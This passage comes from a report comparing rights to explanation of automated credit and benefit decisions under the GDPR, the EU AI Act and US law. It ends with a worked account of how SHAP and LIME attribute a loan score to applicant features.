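The GDPR expressly guarantees this explanation for decisions "based solely on automated processing". Credit bureaus could therefore argue that they only calculate a score and the bank makes the decision, while the bank could attribute the decision to the bureau's score. The CJEU rejected the bureaus' argument in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, the German credit bureau (C-634/21). According to EU Law Radar, the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the company that receives it "draws strongly on" it. Without that ruling, Dun & Bradstreet could have referred CK to the phone operator for an explanation.

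The applicant still has to show that the score was decisive, and national courts have been strict about this. In Austria, a man asked a credit bureau to explain its logic after a mail-order company had looked up his score. A lower court ruled in his favour because such scores could lead the company to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments. The highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), overturned the ruling in June because the lower court had not identified any actual decision about him, and the mere possibility of one was not enough. The OLG Nürnberg, a German appeal court, had also held in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) that a mere possibility of influence was not enough.

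Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, complained that most German civil courts had simply found new arguments for their old case law. Three weeks later, on 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four cases in which people wanted SCHUFA to explain their scores. SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the cases went back to the appeal court in Dresden. But according to Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, the judges also named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, explains that if a refusal comes shortly after SCHUFA has sent a score, courts must now presume that the score caused it.

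Rijo reports that the German judges also said that where a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It cannot refuse merely by calling its method a business secret. Such an explanation requires more than a counterfactual, and for some models there is no simple one. In the loan formula, a high income is worth 10 points to someone with high debt and 40 points to someone with low debt, so no single weight describes the effect of income. A post-hoc method could report an average, but it is unclear whether that would satisfy the court in Dresden.

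The judges also doubted whether the right covers the "base score" that SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. This fits the CJEU's treatment of CK, who was entitled to an explanation of the particular assessment that led to the operator's refusal.

Hubrig objects that people now have to lose a loan or a flat before they can find out how the scoring works, which reduces the right to a tool for limiting damage afterwards. The text of the GDPR partly supports the courts, because it ties the right to this information to automated decisions. But it requires the information "at least in those cases", so it does not clearly rule out a wider right.

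Since spring 2026, SCHUFA has been replacing the disputed model with a score based on twelve criteria, which it presents as more transparent. If consumers can work out the new score themselves, SCHUFA will have avoided much of the problem by changing the model. A new German statutory rule on scoring also took effect on 20 November 2026. It was meant to provide legal certainty after the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling, but Bitkom (2026), a German industry association, said a February draft failed to do so.

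### The GDPR right and Article 86 compared

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The controller, which can be a credit bureau | The deployer, such as a bank |
| Human involvement | Only fully automated decisions for certain, but these include a score on which someone else draws strongly | A person may make the decision on the basis of the system's output |
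| What it covers | Automated processing of personal data, with or without AI | Most high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III |
| What to explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and the consequences | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |

The difference in who must explain could have mattered to CK. Under the GDPR, she asked the company that calculated the score, but under Article 86 she would ask the phone operator, which made the final decision.

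Radtke finds no significant difference in scope between the two rights. Any decision about a specific person involves that person's data, so the GDPR's limitation to personal data excludes almost nothing. This is convincing, but Radtke seems to underrate the effect of human involvement. Suppose a bank runs its own model, and a loan officer considers evidence besides the score before refusing the loan. The applicant would have a weak claim under the GDPR, because the decision isn't fully automated and no outside company supplied the score, and would have to rely on Article 86. In other cases the GDPR reaches further. For example, it covers a fully automated refusal of car insurance, which Annex III does not.

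Some decisions fall under both the GDPR right and Article 86, and Article 86 then applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the explanation. In a footnote to *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply at all where the GDPR right does. Radtke's view fits the words "to the extent" better. On that view, Article 86 adds little on the main elements of a decision but still helps explain the AI system's role, for instance where several systems interact.

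BEUC also argues that the Dun & Bradstreet judgment should guide the interpretation of Article 86, because the GDPR and the AI Act both concern a right to explanation and both use the word "meaningful". The shared wording is modest evidence, since the GDPR requires information about "the logic involved" and the AI Act requires explanations of the decision. BEUC's argument about purpose is stronger. The CJEU based the content of the GDPR right on what people need to contest a decision, and the AI Act's recitals similarly describe the explanation as a basis for exercising rights. If courts accept this argument, explanations under Article 86 will also have to reflect what the model actually did. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), the companion report to the Austrian social affairs ministry's manuals on Article 86, also considers the article together with the relevant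 parts of the GDPR.

BEUC would go much further than the judgment. It wants explanations to help consumers recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data, poor validation or ineffective human oversight, so that they can complain to a market surveillance authority. It also asks the Commission for guidelines that encourage deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked, and require them to give prompt reasons if they refuse a request for an explanation. BEUC campaigned for Article 86, but its proposals are hard to find in the article's text. No post-hoc method could supply most of the information BEUC wants. For example, a list of the features behind a score of 30 cannot show whether the provider validated the model properly or whether the loan officer was free to overrule it.

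The GDPR right to an explanation may change. Loschelder's *Nicht alles hat Personenbezug* (March 2026), a German law firm's article on the limits of Article 15, mentioned that an adjustment to the right of access was under discussion as part of the Digital Omnibus, the EU's package of amendments to its digital laws. The right to an explanation is part of the right of access, so new limits could affect it too. For systems listed in Annex III, Article 86 might then require some of the explanations that the GDPR no longer did.

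## What US executive orders required and what still applies

US executive orders on AI do not give people a right to an explanation like the GDPR right that let CK go to court in the Austrian credit case. The orders usually end by stating that they create no right enforceable against the government. Americans who want to know why a model's output counted against them must rely on the detailed rules that agencies follow, if those rules include a president's principles, or on older statutes that do not mention AI.

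### Order 13960 and the Blueprint

Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed in December 2020, lists nine principles for federal agencies' use of AI, two of which relate to explanation. The "understandable" principle requires agencies to ensure that subject matter experts, users and others, "as appropriate", can sufficiently understand the operations and outcomes of their AI applications. The "transparent" principle requires agencies to disclose relevant information about their use of AI to Congress and the public, as far as practicable.

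Suppose the US Department of Agriculture, which lends directly to farmers, used the loan formula from the running example. As under Article 13 of the AI Act, its staff could learn roughly what a score of 30 means from past borrowers' default rates. The principle arguably requires more, because it covers the system's operations as well as its outcomes. But it sets no test for whether someone understands the system, and "others, as appropriate" does not clearly include the farmer.

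*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) points out that neither Biden nor Trump rescinded the order, and that in 2022 Congress told the White House budget office to draw on the order's nine principles in its guidance to agencies. The "understandable" principle is therefore still federal policy, but it leaves almost everything to whoever writes the detailed rules.

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House science office published in October 2022, is much more specific. Under its principle of notice and explanation, people should know how and why an automated system contributed to an outcome that affects them, even if the system was only one of several inputs. Explanations should be technically valid, meaningful and useful, and suited to the level of risk.

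A technical companion to the Blueprint comes close to a policy on post-hoc explanations. It allows an explanation to simplify or approximate if this is done in a scientifically supportable way, and it suggests calculating error ranges for the explanation where appropriate. In settings with severe consequences, such as criminal justice, it says designers should use only fully transparent models, so that people can explain the system's behaviour in advance rather than interpret a decision afterwards. Under this guidance, a farm-loan office might use a model that needs a well-tested approximation to explain it, but a court should not use such a model to set bail.

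The Blueprint was only a white paper, so no agency had to follow it. Its influence depended on which of its ideas appeared in later, binding documents.

### Order 14110: notice and remedies

Biden signed Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. Section 10.1(b)(iv) told the budget office to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. The practices were to include, "where appropriate":

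- consulting the public
- assessing the quality of the data
- assessing and reducing discrimination
- giving notice that AI is in use
- monitoring and evaluating the system
- giving people human consideration and remedies when a decision goes against them

According to the order, these practices came from the Blueprint and from a risk framework by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency. The Blueprint's principle was "notice and explanation", but the order included only notice. Because the list was not exhaustive, the budget office could still ask for explanations, but it did not have to do so to carry out the order in full.

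The order came closest to requiring an account of individual decisions in its section on public benefits. It required the Secretary of Agriculture to issue guidance to the state and local bodies that run the department's benefit programmes. One aim was to make it possible to audit, and if necessary correct, "the logic used to arrive at an individual decision", so that appeals could be evaluated.

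This passage was written for the people who review appeals. A reviewer would need to learn how a family's data led to a refusal, and a post-hoc explanation could help with that. Correcting the logic would require someone with the power to change the model. A parallel instruction to the health department mentioned notice to recipients and appeals to human reviewers, but not telling recipients the reasons for decisions.

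For private companies, the relevant passage is section 8(a), which addressed independent regulatory agencies such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). These agencies have traditionally had some distance from the White House, and the order's definition of "agency" excluded them. The order could therefore only encourage them, "as they deem appropriate", to consider using their powers, including to clarify how transparent AI models should be and how well companies should be able to explain their use of these models.

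Explaining how a bank uses a model is easier than explaining the model's output, because the bank can describe its procedure without knowing why one applicant scored 30. A regulator that wanted more could have cited the order's language on the transparency of models. Either way, the order imposed nothing on banks, and the CFPB had already taken a stricter position the year before.

### The budget office's memo and its footnote

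The budget office made the practices binding on agencies in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), known as memo M-24-10. Shalanda Young, the director of the budget office, signed it in March 2024. It gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to apply the minimum practices to "rights-impacting" AI or stop using it. AI was rights-impacting if its output was a principal basis for a decision that significantly affected someone's civil rights, opportunities or access to government services.

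An agency using an easily readable scorecard had the same duties under these rules as one using a neural network. Friedler and Selbst stress that the memo's definition of AI set no minimum level of complexity, so it covered ordinary regression models such as the one the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to estimate patients' health risks.

When AI led to an adverse decision about someone, such as a denial of benefits, the agency had to notify that person. The notice had to include a way to contact the agency and, where applicable, information about the right to appeal. Where practicable, the agency also had to offer timely human reconsideration and a convenient way to opt out of the AI in favour of a human.

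Young's only requirement on explanation was that agencies comply with "any existing obligations to provide explanations" when they made such decisions. An agency that already had to give reasons still had to give them when it used AI, but the requirement created no new duty to explain.

Many agencies already had to give reasons for their decisions. Since 1946, the Administrative Procedure Act has generally required agencies to state the grounds briefly when they deny a written application. Social Security law requires unfavourable decisions to set out the evidence and the reasons in understandable language. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution entitles welfare recipients to notice of the reasons before the government ends their payments. Federal farm-loan offices, like private banks, must also follow the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which entitles applicants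 to the reasons for a credit denial.

Under footnote 50, such an explanation might cover how and why an agency made a decision with AI. Agencies need not provide "a perfect breakdown" of how a machine learning system reached its conclusion, because exact explanations may not be technically feasible. They should still describe the general nature of the decision through context, such as the data it relied on, the design of the AI and the wider process the system operates in. The explanation should be "technologically valid, meaningful, useful, and as simply stated as possible", and more comprehensive for higher-risk decisions.

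The footnote is easier for black-box models to satisfy than the Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The farm-loan office could follow the footnote's suggestions by truthfully telling an applicant that its model considers income, debt and job tenure, that engineers trained it on past loans, and that an officer makes the final decision. But every applicant would get the same explanation, and the Court's judgment requires an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's own data.

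The word "valid" would have constrained an agency that did use a post-hoc method. The phrase it appears in closely follows the Blueprint's "technically valid, meaningful and useful", and suggests that an explanation tool must describe the model truthfully, even if incompletely. A letter that gave the applicant's long job tenure as a reason for her low score would be invalid on any reading. But the footnote leaves out the Blueprint's more precise advice on scientifically supportable simplification and error ranges, so an agency would have had little guidance on how close an approximation needs to be.

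The footnote's premise also applies only to some models, since an exact explanation of a scorecard is technically feasible. An agency that chose a neural network over a scorecard would therefore have made its explanations harder and then benefited from the allowance for difficult cases. M-24-10 did nothing to discourage this choice, while the Blueprint's companion discouraged it by reserving the most serious decisions for transparent models.

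The memo also required training for staff who used the systems, so that they could interpret the AI's output and counter automation bias, much as under Article 14 of the AI Act. An agency without access to a vendor's code, model or data had to test the system another way, for instance by querying it and observing the outputs. Many post-hoc methods need the same kind of access, so an agency able to carry out these tests could probably have computed explanations too.

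If an agency ignored the memo and gave a benefits claimant no notice, the claimant could complain to the agency or to a member of Congress, but could not sue under the memo. Young noted that the memo "does not create rights or obligations for the public". It also excluded national security systems, and an agency's chief AI officer could waive individual requirements.

### What the reversal removed

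Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 with Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders. The memo M-24-10 remained in effect for the time being. Three days later, Trump signed Order 14179, which directed his advisers to "immediately review" all policies and other actions taken under the revoked order and gave the budget office sixty days to revise the memo (Federal Register, 2025).

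Two statutes, from 2020 and 2022, required the budget office to issue guidance, so it could not withdraw M-24-10 without replacing it. It issued the replacement, M-25-21, on 3 April 2025. The duty to notify individuals had taken effect on 1 December 2024, so it applied for about four months.

M-25-21 merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, high-impact AI. According to Friedler and Selbst, the new category covers largely the same systems, although the new list of uses presumed to be high-impact leaves out many in education, such as influencing admissions or detecting cheating. Agencies must still test a high-impact system before they use it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and provide human review and appeals. They must also stop using a system that does not comply. The memo gave them a year to adopt these practices, so the deadline passed in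 April 2026.

The new memo dropped the requirements to notify people of adverse decisions and to let them opt out. The notice requirement had included the sentence on existing duties to explain and footnote 50, so those were dropped too. The statutes and court decisions behind those duties still apply, but agencies no longer have any central guidance on how to meet them with a model that nobody can interpret.

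This also makes the remaining right of appeal less useful. A refusal letter will usually give the official grounds and explain how to appeal, but it need not mention that the grounds are based on a model's score. The farmer may therefore argue about the wrong thing, for instance by sending more evidence of income when the model is using an incorrect debt figure. Under M-24-10, the farmer would at least have known to ask about the model.

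Agencies must still publish inventories of their AI uses, and the consolidated list for 2024 had more than two thousand entries. A farmer could in principle look up the loan office's system there, but the inventories describe systems in general and don't explain any individual's score.

### The case for continuity

Friedler and Selbst are nevertheless struck most by how much stayed the same. The new administration was hostile to much of Biden's programme, but it kept the definition of AI, the list of minimum practices for the most consequential systems, the chief AI officers and the rule that agencies must stop using non-compliant systems. Much of the wording also survived, although the memo shrank from about 14,700 words to 9,700. In some places it is hard to tell whether the editors wanted to change the policy or only shorten the text.

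Friedler and Selbst argue that a new government has good reason to edit the existing memos instead of starting again, because any large organisation needs something between principles and daily practice. A principle such as "understandable" is too vague to guide an agency's work, while separate instructions for two thousand systems would be unmanageable. The memos' requirements are concrete enough for the budget office to check and general enough to cover systems dealing with subjects as different as invasive bullfrogs and veterans' suicide risk. Friedler and Selbst add that the statutes and some returning officials also contributed to the continuity between governments.

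Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to M-24-10, so she has some interest in finding that the work survived. The evidence for structural continuity is still strong, since anyone can compare the two texts, but it does not extend to explanation. Friedler and Selbst themselves read the removal of notice and opt-out as a shift from individual rights towards managing risk. The remaining requirements mostly cover what an agency does internally, and most of its obligations to the person affected are gone.

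They compare this shift with the EU's AI Act, which also regulates by level of risk. The comparison holds for Articles 11, 13 and 14, but Article 86 of the Act also gives individuals a right to an explanation, whereas M-25-21 removed the nearest American equivalent. Governments can regulate by risk and still require explanations. Friedler and Selbst describe a Canadian system in which agencies answer a questionnaire about each planned use of AI, and a higher risk score brings stricter procedural requirements, including on explainability.

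### Orders since April 2025

Executive Order 14319, the order on "woke AI" that Trump signed in July 2025, contains a different kind of transparency duty. It tells agencies to buy only large language models, the technology behind chatbots, that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Vendors can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing a model's standing instructions, specifications or evaluations. The order tells the budget office to avoid requiring vendors to disclose a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, where practicable.

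The budget office's memo on this order, M-26-04 of December 2025, directs agencies to obtain documents such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's training, abilities and limits. Agencies also need a way for users to report unacceptable outputs. These documents are useful, but they do little to explain why a model produced a particular output. An agency could hold all of them and still be unable to tell a family why a language model had marked their application as doubtful.

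Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), could have more effect on explanations because it targets state laws. It directs the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court, and it criticises Colorado's 2024 AI law by name. As first passed, the Colorado law required companies to give people the principal reasons for adverse decisions made with high-risk AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but lawsuits and pressure over federal funding may make other states less willing to pass similar laws.

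The 2026 orders dealt with other matters. One from June concerned cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). In September, Trump ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. The order uses the current statutory definition of AI, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), and agencies do not have to change documents they have already issued. M-25-21 therefore covers the same systems as before. In the same order, Trump asked for a draft law with a new definition by 28 November, which could change the memo's coverage if Congress passed it.

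On the same day, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on the safety of the most advanced models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) adds that it leaves room for later federal legislation. The accord's measures might help auditors find out whether a developer is managing its models safely, but they are not designed to help a loan applicant, whose bank did not sign the accord.

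### What private lenders owe by statute

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop discrimination in lending. The Act has required private lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons since Congress amended it in 1976, long before any of these orders. Under the CFPB's Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them.

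The duty to give reasons is the same whether a person or a model made the decision, so applicants do not have to argue that a score was decisive, as German consumers did with SCHUFA. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Under Regulation B, a lender may not tell applicants only that they failed to reach the qualifying score. A bank that replied only that the score was 30 and the cutoff 50, which the narrow reading of Article 86 would allow, would therefore break US law.

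According to the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose a principal reason for a refusal even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example.

The law does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. For the loan applicant in the example, "income too low" and "debt too high" would probably be enough. The lender would not have to tell her that either improvement alone would raise her score only to 40, so she could spend a year increasing her income and be refused again. The German judges who wanted SCHUFA to explain how it weighed different kinds of data asked for considerably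 more.

The commentary also describes how a lender with a scoring system can select the reasons. One method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. Another uses the average among all applicants. Both methods date from the era of scorecards and assume that each factor has its own points.

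This assumption fails for the loan formula. The lowest passing score is 70, which people get with a high income, low debt and a short job tenure. Compared with them, the applicant is missing 10 points for high income, 10 for low debt and 30 for having both. Because the 30 points belong to neither factor alone, a lender has to divide them somehow before it can rank the factors. Many feature attribution methods divide shared points like these.

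Here the division hardly matters, because any sensible one lists income and debt in the letter and leaves out job tenure. When a model has several hundred features and the letter has room for only four reasons, the division may determine which reasons the applicant sees. Regulation B does not prescribe a method, and the commentary states that various methods will meet the requirement. Lenders can therefore use post-hoc explanations, as long as the reasons these produce are the real ones.

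The Fair Credit Reporting Act also applies when a lender relies on a credit bureau's score. The lender must give the applicant the score and the key factors that lowered it, usually no more than four. In practice, the bureau or the company that designed the score supplies these factors, so the lender again passes on an explanation it can hardly check.

Unlike the executive orders, these duties come with remedies. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an applicant can sue for actual losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000. However, that act covers only credit, so it doesn't help a rejected job applicant. The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to employment only when the employer has used a report from an outside agency.

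### The consumer bureau on post-hoc methods

In 2020 the CFPB stressed in a post on its website that the rules on refusal notices were flexible enough to accommodate AI models in lending. In May 2022, under a different director, it published a much sterner circular. The bureau said that lenders must still give specific reasons for a refusal, even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. It added that a lender cannot excuse a breach by arguing that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand.

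In a footnote to the circular, the bureau acknowledged that some lenders use post-hoc explanations but noted that these only approximate the model. It said lenders must therefore be able to validate the accuracy of the approximations, which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

Footnote 50 of M-24-10 is more lenient than the bureau's document, though the two documents appeared less than two years apart under the same president. The budget office allowed an agency to give a more general explanation when an exact one is infeasible. The bureau reasoned that a lender cannot comply if it cannot check its explanation, which in effect means that it should not use the model. The difference follows largely from the law behind each document. The budget office was writing its own guidance and could decide how lenient to be, while the bureau was interpreting a statute that already required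 specific and accurate reasons.

The circular does not state how a lender should validate an approximation or how accurate it must be. A lender with the loan formula could check every reason for all eight possible applicants. With several hundred features, nobody can check every possible applicant, so the lender would need statistical tests. These can show that an explanation tool is usually right, but not that it is right about a particular applicant, and the statute entitles each applicant to the reasons for their own refusal. A strict reading of the footnote might rule out many models lenders would like to use.

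A second circular, in September 2023, concerned the wording of the letters. Regulation B includes a sample form with a checklist of common reasons, and some lenders had treated the list as complete. The bureau warned that lenders must not choose the closest item on the form if it does not reflect the real reason. Lenders have to reveal more when their models use more unusual data. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, citing "purchasing history" would probably not be specific enough.

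The bureau's circulars explain how it interprets the law but are not legally binding. In May 2025, under new leadership, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents and promised to issue guidance more sparingly. Lenders can no longer assume that the bureau stands behind the positions it took in 2022 and 2023, or that it would bring a case based on them. But the bureau cannot change the statute by changing its guidance, and the commentary on Regulation B required accurate reasons before the circulars existed. In court, an applicant could still make the argument about unvalidated approximations.

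### Tests of explanation tools on credit models

Whether lenders can meet this standard is partly an empirical question. FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre in Washington, studied it with the Stanford researchers Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess and published the first results in 2022. The researchers applied explanation tools from seven participating technology companies, along with widely used open-source methods, to models that predicted whether borrowers would default. The models ranged from traditional regressions to neural networks.

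For refusal notices, the researchers wanted to know whether a tool named features that drove the model's decision (fidelity) and whether different tools named the same ones. One way to test fidelity is to change the features a tool named and see how far the predicted risk falls. In the loan example, a tool that named income and debt would pass, because changing both raises the score from 30 to 80. A tool that named job tenure would fail, because a shorter tenure lowers the score to 20.

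Some of the tools reliably identified features that mattered to the model's refusals, for both simple and complex models. This suggests that post-hoc explanations of credit models can be useful, and it gives lenders a way to begin the validation that the CFPB asked for. However, the tools differed in performance and did not all agree with one another, and none was best on every test. FinRegLab concluded that the quality of the explanations depends heavily on choosing a suitable tool, setting it up carefully and understanding the data behind the model.

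Passing such a test is also easier than satisfying the statute. Regulation B requires lenders to state the principal reasons, but a tool passes if the features it names have a large effect on the score. Several different sets of features may do so, and two tools could both pass yet produce different letters for the same applicant. The companies in the study also volunteered their products for evaluation, so a lender that buys another tool, or uses one of these on its own model, would have to repeat the tests before relying on the results.

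## How the main post-hoc methods produce an explanation

The explanation tools that FinRegLab tested did not always identify the same features for the same refusal. One reason may be that their methods produce different kinds of explanation. Some divide a score among the features, some look for a change that would reverse the decision, and some build a simpler model that imitates the original.

Many financial firms already use several methods side by side. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms, conducted with the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. Of the firms that used AI, 81 per cent used some explanation method, and 64 per cent used Shapley values, a form of feature attribution. Engineers rarely have to program these methods themselves. *Explainability*, an engineering guide to the AI Act from the appliedAI Institute,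 lists ready-made Python packages for the two best known, SHAP and LIME, and suggests that using these packages could count as best practice.

### Shapley attributions (SHAP)

A Shapley attribution shows how much each feature contributed to the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among its members. Researchers later applied his rule to models by treating the features as the team and the model's output as the winnings. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known form of this idea.

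The calculation needs a reference input to compare the applicant with. A natural choice is a person who only just passes, as in one of the methods in the commentary on Regulation B. That person (I = 1, D = 1, T = 0) scores 70 and the applicant scores 30, so the difference to explain is −40.

One could start from the reference and switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time, noting how the score changes. But the result depends on the order. If income switches first, the score falls from 70 to 30, because the 10 points for a high income disappear along with the 30 for combining it with low debt. If debt has already switched, those 30 points have gone, and switching income costs only 10. A Shapley value is the average change over every possible order. For feature i it is

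φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, and the sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the score of a person who has the applicant's values for the features in S and the reference values for the rest. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S switch before i. For income, there are four sets to consider:

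| Features that have already switched | Score before income switches | Score after | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | −40 | 1/3 |
| Debt | 30 | 20 | −10 | 1/6 |
| Tenure | 80 | 40 | −40 | 1/6 |
| Debt and tenure | 40 | 30 | −10 | 1/3 |

Multiplying each change by its weight and adding the results gives −25 for income. Debt has the same role in the formula, so it also gets −25. Switching tenure adds 10 points regardless of the order, so tenure gets +10. The three figures sum to −40, the whole difference between the two scores.

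This splits the 30 points that belong to income and debt jointly, so each feature gets its own 10 points and half of the shared 30. Lundberg and Lee give a mathematical argument for the rule. They consider all explanations that add up one number per feature, and require that the numbers sum to the model's output, that a missing feature get zero, and that a feature's number not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Once "missing" is defined, only Shapley values meet all three requirements.

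The equal split also seems to match most people's intuition. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed 34 people a small model in which having both a fever and a cough raises a patient's risk from 20 to 80. When asked to divide the 60 points between the symptoms, the largest group split them equally. This support is modest because the participants could see the whole model, which applicants normally can't.

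The theorem does not specify what the applicant is compared with, and a different reference would give different attributions. In practice, engineers usually compare the applicant with many people at once. As Günther and colleagues explain, the common version of SHAP takes the difference between the applicant's score and the model's average prediction and divides it among the input features. The result is the same as computing the attributions against each reference person separately and then averaging them.

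Engineers must also decide how to fill in the features that have not switched yet. The usual "interventional" approach copies them from reference people, even if the resulting combination is unrealistic, so the model may have to score a 22-year-old with twenty years in the same job. The "conditional" approach averages the model's output over the kinds of people who really have the feature values already switched in. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe a long dispute over the choice. Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional approach for almost all purposes because the conditional one confuses correlation with causation, while Aas and colleagues object that unrealistic combinations can produce implausibly large attributions.

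The interventional approach seems safer for a bank that has to explain the procedure it "actually applied". The conditional approach can attribute part of a prediction to a feature the model ignores, only because that feature correlates with one the model uses. For example, if people with high incomes tend to own their homes, home ownership could appear in the letter even though the model does not use it.

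### When Shapley values are exact

The loan formula has three features and therefore only eight sets, few enough to compute its Shapley values exactly. The number of sets doubles with each additional feature, so twenty features give more than a million. Sarpong and Commey regard exact calculation as generally infeasible beyond twenty features. Most methods therefore take a sample. The simplest draws some orders at random and averages the changes. With only one order, it would report either −40 or −10 for the loan applicant's income. More orders bring the average closer to −25, but halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

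Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP calculates the same Shapley values by weighted regression. It mixes the applicant's features with the reference features in many combinations, runs the model on each mixture, and fits a sum of feature effects to the scores. The sum must exactly equal the model's score for both the applicant and the reference. The regression returns the exact Shapley values if it uses every combination, and an estimate if it uses only a few thousand out of billions.

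For the loan formula, the regression again gives −25, −25 and +10. The fitted sum equals the true score for four of the eight possible people and is 15 points too high for the other four, who have a high income or low debt but not both. No simple sum could do much better, because the formula contains an interaction. Even exact Shapley values are averages, so the model can behave differently from what one would expect from them.

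Lundberg and colleagues' Tree SHAP is a much faster method for models made of decision trees. It works through each tree once and tracks what proportion of all the feature sets would end up at each leaf, so it doesn't have to examine the sets one by one. In their test, it explained a prediction from 1,000 trees with 100 features in 0.08 seconds. The results are exact for the reference data the engineers choose, which can be a set of reference people or the counts of training cases stored in the trees. These two options give different attributions when features are correlated.

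This matters for lending because gradient boosting, which combines many small trees, was by far the most popular type of model in the UK survey, with 32 per cent of all uses. A lender that has access to the trees in such a model has little reason to rely on sampled values. Tree SHAP has to read the model's structure, while Kernel SHAP only needs to query the model. A third of the AI uses in the survey came from outside suppliers, and a bank that can only send queries to its vendor's model may have to estimate values that the vendor could easily compute exactly.

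Lundberg and colleagues also offer a fuller explanation that reports interactions separately. For the loan applicant, it gives −40 for low income, −40 for high debt, +10 for tenure and +30 for the interaction of income and debt. Low income or high debt alone would lose the applicant the 30-point bonus, so both −40s include that loss. The applicant can lose the bonus only once, so the +30 corrects for the double counting. Unlike the simple attributions, these four numbers are enough to work out the scores of all eight possible applicants. However, a model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs, far too many to list in a letter.

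### Local linear surrogates (LIME)

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME a year before SHAP appeared. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour near one case and presents the simple model as the explanation. A complicated model may look fairly simple if one considers only people similar to the applicant, much as a short stretch of a winding road can look straight.

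The procedure starts by generating variants of the applicant with some features changed, and querying the model for the score of each. It then gives every variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the applicant, and looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · ( f(z) − g(z) )² + Ω(g)

The sum covers all the variants z, where f(z) is the real model's score for a variant, g(z) is the simple model's score and π(z) is the variant's weight. The term Ω(g) penalizes complexity, usually by limiting how many features g may use. A lender that wanted four reasons for a refusal letter could set the limit at four. The simple model is typically a weighted sum, and its coefficients are the explanation.

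For the loan applicant, the narrowest neighbourhood contains her and the three people who each differ from her in one feature. She scores 30, and they score 40, 40 and 20. A weighted sum fits these four scores exactly and gives 10 points each to income, debt and tenure. The 30-point interaction doesn't affect any of these scores, because none of the four people has both a high income and low debt.

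If all eight possible people count equally, the best-fitting sum is

12.5 + 25·I + 25·D + 10·T

Income and debt now get 25 points each, halfway between the 10 and 40 points that either can be worth. This sum is off by 7.5 points for everyone, including the applicant, who gets 22.5 instead of 30.

If each additional change to the applicant's features halves a variant's weight, income gets 20 points. An engineer can get any figure from just above 10 up to 25 by adjusting how quickly the weights shrink. Each figure correctly describes the same model and applicant in the sense that it is the best fit for its neighbourhood, and LIME's formula does not set the size of that neighbourhood. Someone who reads "income: 10 points" in a report therefore needs to know how large the neighbourhood was.

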